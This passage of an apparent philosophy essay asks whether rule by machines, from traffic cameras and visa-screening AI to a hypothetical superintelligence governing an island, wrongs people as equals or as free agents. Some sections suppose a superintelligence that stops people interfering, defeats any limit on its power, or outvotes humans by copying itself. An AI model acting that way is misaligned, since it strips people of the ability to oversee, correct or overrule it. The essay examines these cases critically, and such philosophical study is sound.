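The count also looks less favourable in a colony, because a colony seldom has only one ruler. If the law places every settler above every colonised person, five equals under two settlers form ten unequal pairs, as many as in the ladder, and under three settlers they form fifteen. Colonial rulers have also often added ranks among the colonised. In Rwanda, the Belgians governed mainly through Tutsi chiefs, and in the 1930s they issued identity cards that fixed each person as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa.

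When France abolished slavery in Madagascar by decree, it removed the masters' legal power but did not make people there treat one another as equals. In parts of the highlands, many families of free descent still refuse to let their children marry the descendants of slaves.

Abolition did not require conquest. In 1877, nineteen years before the annexation, the Malagasy government freed the slaves whose families came from Mozambique. It acted partly under British pressure and left most of the island's slaves in bondage, so nobody can say how much longer the rest would have waited. A slave in 1896 might reasonably have preferred freedom under the French to waiting. But the French could have offered other choices, and they ruled Madagascar for another sixty-four years after freeing the slaves.

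## Does the objection to hierarchy apply when the ruler is not human?

Kolodny's claim against inferiority is only a claim against being inferior to another natural person, meaning an individual human being. The governors who ruled Madagascar for France were natural persons, as are dictators and kings. If a machine rules an island and no human being controls the machine, its rule does not put anyone beneath another natural person.

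If the newcomer who abolished the ranking of the five farmhands is a machine, the number of unequal pairs of natural persons falls from ten to zero, rather than to five as it would with a human newcomer. Anna could complain that a human newcomer had set himself above her, but on Kolodny's theory she cannot make that complaint about the machine.

The restriction to natural persons fits many cases. A storm may keep a fishing crew ashore for a week, but nobody thinks the sea outranks them. If a harbourmaster keeps them ashore just as long because he enjoys it, they lose the same catch and also have a complaint about how he treats them.

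The restriction is less plausible if we take "human" literally. Suppose intelligent aliens conquered the island, gave orders and made people kneel whenever an alien passed. It would be odd to deny that the aliens had set people beneath them just because the aliens were not human. Like the sea, they have power, but they also have authority and receive regard, and a superintelligence might have all three.

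Whether the restriction should cover a ruling machine depends on why people have claims against inferiority, which Sharp complains that Kolodny does not explain. A claim to better housing rests on a familiar interest in living well, but Kolodny names no similar interest behind the claim against inferiority. Sharp mentions two possible explanations without settling on either. Hierarchies may be bad because they damage people's agency and flourishing, in which case a machine's rule could do the same. Or they may deny agents the respect they deserve, in which case it matters whether a machine can respect or disrespect people.

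### Fines without policemen

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that relational egalitarians should welcome machines in government. They define rule by automation as any process that replaces human discretion in administering, enforcing or judging the law. An example is a camera that fines every driver who runs a red light, whereas a policeman at the same junction might let a driver off because he knows her father.

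One argument about equality draws on the legal scholar Paul Gowder, who holds that the rule of law has three requirements. Officials must act only on reasonable, good-faith interpretations of existing rules. The state must publish its rules and explain how it applies them. Neither the rules nor the interpretations may draw irrelevant distinctions between people. An official who twists a rule for his own ends gains power over the people he deals with, and one who applies it differently to rich and poor creates a hierarchy between them. A machine may misinterpret a rule, but it cannot do so in bad faith because it has no ends of its own.

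Sparks and Jayaram also use Kolodny's point that nobody is subordinate to the dead people who wrote our inherited laws, because we have no continuing social relations with them. Sparks and Jayaram think nobody is subordinate to a machine either, and machines, unlike the dead, can issue fines and judge cases.

The rest of their argument concerns freedom, which they, like Pettit, understand as the absence of domination. On Pettit's account only an agent can dominate people, so a machine without a will cannot. A police officer can, but Pettit thinks an officer's discretion is harmless provided that people can contest the officer's decisions, have good grounds to trust the officer, and share control of the laws being applied, and that those laws rest on reasons everyone can accept.

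Sparks and Jayaram disagree. Where the law allows a search on "reasonable suspicion", the authorities often defer to the officer's view of what is reasonable, so anyone who walks past the officer still depends on his will. Pettit might reply that somebody has to exercise discretion, but Sparks and Jayaram think machines have made this false.

### Whose will does the machine carry out?

An obvious objection is that machines carry out the wishes of whoever designs or installs them. A minister who dislikes a certain town could automate benefit payments using a rule under which hardly anyone there qualifies. Sparks and Jayaram would point out that the minister can no longer refuse a particular applicant because she once insulted him. People can learn the rule in advance and plan around it, and they gain nothing by flattering him.

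Sparks and Jayaram's stronger reply is that a machine does not transmit the will of a few people if the people's representatives install it, citizens can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept. A bank's program for judging loan applications might meet none of these conditions, and then it would serve the bankers' interests. An appeal to a human official would bring back some discretion, but they think an automated first decision is still an improvement, because even a decision that someone later reverses has consequences.

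The point about the minister's moods supports the case for freedom more than the case for equality. If the valley whose custom gives eldest sons first use of the mill installed an automatic gate to enforce it, their sisters would still have to wait, even though a gate has no malice. The sisters might even be worse off, since a kind miller would sometimes have let one of them in early.

Sparks and Jayaram discuss a similar difficulty. Dorothea Gädeke, a political philosopher, describes a mugger in a park who could overpower both men and women. In a sexist society, he can expect punishment for robbing a man but not for robbing a woman. Gädeke concludes that the system dominates women even when there is no mugger in the park. Automating the courts would not help these women unless someone also changed the rules.

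### Someone to blame

Sparks and Jayaram admit that people would probably feel uneasy if a machine sentenced them to prison, even if the sentence were perfectly just. They try to explain this unease by looking at what human judges add to a society of equals. One possibility is that a human judge has a reason not to be harsh because she might someday stand trial herself, though judges rarely become defendants in practice.

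Another possibility is that the judge and the prisoner could have had each other's lives, so he can see her decision as that of a community of equals. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is enough. If a state chose a few children by lot to rule for life, anyone could have been chosen, but nobody would call the result a democracy.

Sparks and Jayaram prefer the explanation that evaluation goes both ways. The judge evaluates the prisoner, but the prisoner can also blame and resent the judge, which may affect her because she is human. People influence officials partly through such reactions. Someone who learns that a clerk had no choice but to follow the rules can still complain, but he can no longer blame the clerk. If a machine made the decision, he could try to blame its designer, who may not have foreseen his case. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure whether equality requires someone to blame or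 whether it is enough to be able to criticise a machine's decisions.

### A machine that makes the law

A traffic camera has no will or discretion, but the system that rules Marta and Pavel's island decides whether there will be traffic lights. It makes the law as well as applying it, and it has to decide cases that the rules don't cover. It also fails the conditions that Sparks and Jayaram set, because the islanders have no representatives who can change it and no court of appeal outside it.

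Discretion alone might not make the system anyone's superior. If a formula that nobody understood set everyone's taxes, the islanders would be subject to it much as a fishing crew is subject to the weather. But a system that pursues aims for years, changes its plans when they fail and stops people from interfering looks much more like an agent. It need not be conscious to count as one. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List have argued that companies and states can be agents, though few people think a company has feelings.

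In a footnote, Sparks and Jayaram concede that people could fittingly blame a highly advanced AI if it had something equivalent to a will, but they set this case aside as remote from their concerns. A machine with enough of a will to deserve blame presumably also has enough to dominate people. If so, their main argument does not apply to it.

If the system has no will, therefore, it dominates nobody, but nobody can fittingly blame it either. If it has a will, Pavel can blame it for raising his taxes, but he also depends on its will. Blaming it would probably achieve less than blaming a human judge, because the system would not need Pavel's good opinion, whereas a judge may worry that Pavel is right.

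### Visa officers and dice

Governments already use AI systems to evaluate visa applications, monitor interviews and identify security risks. In *Dehumanising Borders*, Branford (2026) asks whether such systems could make border control less unequal. Germans need a full visa for only 16 of the 54 African countries, while citizens of all 54 must go through the German visa process. According to figures from 2018, Germany rejected about 22 per cent of African applicants but only about 2 per cent of North Americans and Australians. Rejected applicants often get no specific reason. AI could in principle help, because it does not get tired and could consider each applicant's circumstances in more detail than an overworked official can.

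Branford still opposes rule by machines, partly because existing systems may reproduce the prejudices in past decisions and often cannot explain their results. But he would object even to a system without these faults. He thinks that relating to people as equals requires recognising their moral claims, which a machine cannot do, so nobody can stand in a relation of equality with one. Sparks and Jayaram, by contrast, welcome machines because nobody can stand beneath them.

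Branford also thinks the citizens of the country that runs the border exercise power over the applicants, through a chain of officials. Replacing the officials with a machine hides the citizens' power without reducing it. He compares this to feudal lords who leave decisions about their serfs to the weather, wild animals or dice.

Suppose a lord rolls dice to choose which of his serfs must go to war. The serfs are still beneath him, because he chose to use dice, gave numbers only to the serfs, and can roll again if a favourite's number comes up. Visa applicants judged by an automated system are in a similar position, because citizens can vote to change the system and applicants cannot. Sparks and Jayaram require the people's representatives to install the system, but these representatives do not represent the applicants. Automation could therefore make citizens more equal to their officials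 while leaving applicants as far beneath the citizens as before.

Now suppose the lord gives up all control of the dice and adds numbers for himself and his sons. He is then no longer above the serfs in this matter, just as villagers who toss a coin to decide where to dig their well are not above one another. The island's ruler is like these dice because it rules everyone and nobody controls it, so Branford's comparison with the feudal lords does not apply.

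His view that machines cannot recognise moral claims may not apply to a superintelligence either. He bases this view partly on language models, which he thinks only mimic understanding, and a superintelligence might not share their limits. But it would still rule the islanders, even if it recognised all their claims perfectly.

### The pets of kind owners

In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted the computer scientist Marvin Minsky as saying that computers might one day take control, and "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) argues that being kept as pets would be a disaster even if the computers were kind, because a dog with a kind owner may be free to roam the house, but only for as long as the owner allows it. Sparrow therefore thinks that many people who worry about superintelligence miss the point when they try to ensure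 that it will be friendly to human beings.

Like Sparks and Jayaram, Sparrow relies on Pettit's theory, but he reaches the opposite conclusion because he is discussing a machine that could have desires and act on them. He considers several ways it might avoid dominating people. It might interfere with them only when this served their interests, but a benevolent dictator could do the same and would still dominate them. Sparrow holds that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", which means that rulers must justify what they do and the people must be able to stop them if the justification fails.

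The machine might instead ask people what they want and carry out their wishes. But people who worry about superintelligence say it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, so it would obey people only because it chose to.

The hardest case is a machine that will never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case tests the limits of republican ideas, but he argues that people would still be at the machine's mercy if it could harm them whenever it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it unable to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a machine with that limit would be an agent. If it were not, it would be closer to the traffic camera. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous, because its idea of people's interests might differ from their own.

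### Freedom or equality?

Sparrow writes that freedom requires equality "of a certain sort", so we can ask whether he is defending freedom or equality. People can have either without the other. Two neighbours who can each burn down the other's house whenever they like are equals, but neither can make plans without worrying about the other's temper. A constitutional monarch's subjects are held in lower regard than he is, but they do not depend on his will.

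Sparrow's complaint is mainly about freedom. He allows that free citizens may be rich or poor, provided that none dominates another. By the same reasoning, people could be free alongside a machine a million times cleverer than them if they could reliably stop it from interfering with them. He wants equality in the sense of a limit on differences in power, because people are not free without that limit.

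Sparrow's conclusion is therefore compatible with Kolodny's restriction to natural persons. Pavel could say that the system makes him unfree without making him anyone's inferior. A relational egalitarian could agree with him, count the island as a gain for equality, and still oppose the system.

But Sparrow also objects to the status of a pet, which is a complaint about rank as well as freedom. He expects that people would pander to a superintelligence as dogs try to please whoever feeds them. Most dog owners do not think they are wronging their dogs, presumably because they do not think dogs are their moral equals. The comparison with pets therefore supports a complaint about rank only if the machine is not as far above human beings, morally, as human beings are above dogs.

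### A being that matters more

If hierarchy is wrong because it treats moral equals as unequal, then rule by a superintelligence that mattered more than human beings do might be no more objectionable than a shepherd's rule over his dog. Nobody accuses the shepherd of treating an equal as an inferior when he gives the dog orders.

Philosophers often say that human beings have "full" moral status, as if nothing could have more. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel considers whether a being might have more if it had far more of whatever gives people their standing, such as the capacity for pleasure, reason or friendship. But he points out that we do not normally think that people who feel joy and suffering intensely matter more than calm people, or that more rational people matter more than others. Plausibly, everyone above some threshold counts equally, in which case a superintelligence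 would be our equal, however far above the threshold it was.

Schwitzgebel sees two ways around this. The being might have so much more of the capacity that it differed from us in kind. Or it might have so much more to gain or lose that its interests outweighed ours in practice, even though it had the same formal standing as we do.

The threshold works like the range property that makes Locke's professor and ploughman equals. Anyone who drops the threshold to rank a machine above people has to explain why the professor does not also rank above the ploughman.

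A being might instead have a capacity that people lack and cannot imagine, much as a sea turtle cannot understand cryptocurrency. Human beings have capacities that turtles lack, such as the ability to consider ethical norms, and Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason to think that the list of important capacities ends with ours. Such a capacity would not put the professor above the ploughman, because neither has it. But the islanders could not check whether their ruler had it, and kings have made similar claims about royal blood.

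Higher standing could also depend on how many minds are involved. Schwitzgebel imagines a being that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again, and suggests there may be no fact about whether it counts as one person or a hundred. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom discuss digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources. Such claims might arise because a vast number of mass-produced minds could each benefit from a small amount of resources, or because a single mind has higher moral status.

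Equality could then work against the islanders. If every person had one vote and each copy of the system counted as a person, the system could outvote a million islanders by making a million and one copies of itself, without breaking the rule of equal votes.

Even if a superintelligence mattered more than people, it would not follow that it may rule them. Moral standing determines how much a being's interests count, while ruling requires authority. A parent may send a child to bed, although the two have the same moral standing. Human beings may matter more than deer, but this does not give a person walking in a forest authority over the deer. If a fire threatened both Pavel and the system, the system's higher standing might be a reason to rescue it first, but not to let it decide whom Pavel marries.

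Intelligence does not guarantee moral standing, either. On theories that ground standing in pleasure and pain, a superintelligence that felt nothing would have no moral standing, so the islanders would be taking orders from something with less standing than a dog.

If the system had higher standing, Pavel could no longer complain that he had been placed below an equal. He could still complain that it controls choices that ought to be his, which is Sparrow's complaint about freedom.

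### The case of God

God is a useful test of these arguments because believers think that he is not human, that nobody can resist him, and that he matters more than anyone. In *Should We Want God to Exist?*, Kahane (2011) asks whether God's existence would be good, not whether he exists. Kahane argues that one can coherently want God not to exist, a view he calls anti-theism, and that this view might be correct. Anti-theism does not require denying that God is good.

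Kahane argues in *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?* that if God knows everything, nobody has complete privacy. He also argues that people under God cannot be truly independent or enjoy full moral equality, because they are "deeply dependent subordinates" with a part to play in God's plan. He claims only that something valuable would be missing, not that God does anything wrong, since God cannot help knowing what people think.

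Kolodny's restriction to natural persons implies that nobody has a claim against inferiority to God. Believers who reject human masters but see nothing demeaning in serving God can accept this. But if Kahane is right that subordination to God takes away some of people's equality, then equality requires more than having no natural person as a superior. Sparks and Jayaram's argument does not rule out this loss, because God has a will.

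Sparrow's argument implies that God might not dominate people, even though nobody can overrule or overthrow him. Sparrow suggests that people could be free alongside a ruler that could never want to act against their interests, and theologians usually say that God is good by nature and could not be otherwise. Sparrow thinks a superintelligence would probably not meet this condition. Whether God meets it depends on who decides what people's interests are. Pettit requires power to follow people's interests as they themselves judge them, and a woman who wants to leave her religion may judge her interests differently from God.

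If hierarchy is wrong only because it treats equals as unequal, God does no wrong by ranking above us. A follower of Kant might add that obeying a perfectly rational lawgiver is not demeaning, since he commands only what our own reason would. But Rachels's *God and Moral Autonomy* begins with Kant's remark that kneeling, even to show reverence for heavenly things, is contrary to human dignity. Rachels argues that worship requires people to give up their own moral judgement. He concludes that no being could deserve worship, and therefore that no being could be God. A believer can answer that she worships God because she has judged him to be good, and that she still uses her own moral judgement.

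The philosophers Klaas Kraay and Chris Dragos deny that God's existence could make the world worse overall. They argue that a good God permits an evil only to secure a greater good or prevent a greater evil, so any loss that comes with his existence must be worth it. Kahane replies that this compares the wrong worlds. Suppose a world with God and people has a value of 100, one with God and no people has 80, and one with people and no God has 120. God is right to create people, because 100 is more than 80, but the world with people and no God would be better still.

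Kahane does not invent such figures, and he has accepted that a world with God is probably better overall, because God can compensate for the losses. He argues only that no principle about which evils God would permit can prove that such a world is better.

In *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, Penner develops and defends the argument that it may be rational for a person to prefer that God not exist if his existence would rule out goods that seem to her to make her life meaningful, such as independence. Penner finally rejects this argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism* calls it the most promising argument for anti-theism and reports no general consensus on whether God's existence would be good.

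Kahane's reply to Kraay and Dragos also applies to a superintelligence. If the island's system allows hardship only when something better comes of it, then the system rules well, but it doesn't follow that the islanders are better off than they would be without a ruler.

Kahane (2018), in *If There is a Hole it is Not God-Shaped*, adds that we should not compare a world under God only with the godless world we live in, because many other godless worlds are possible and some may be better than both. People cannot choose among those worlds, but they can choose whether to build a superintelligence and what to let it do. The islanders should therefore compare its rule not only with the island as it was when Pavel depended on Marta, but also with an island where a machine advises them, a budget pays Pavel his 120 crowns a month, and voters can overrule the machine.
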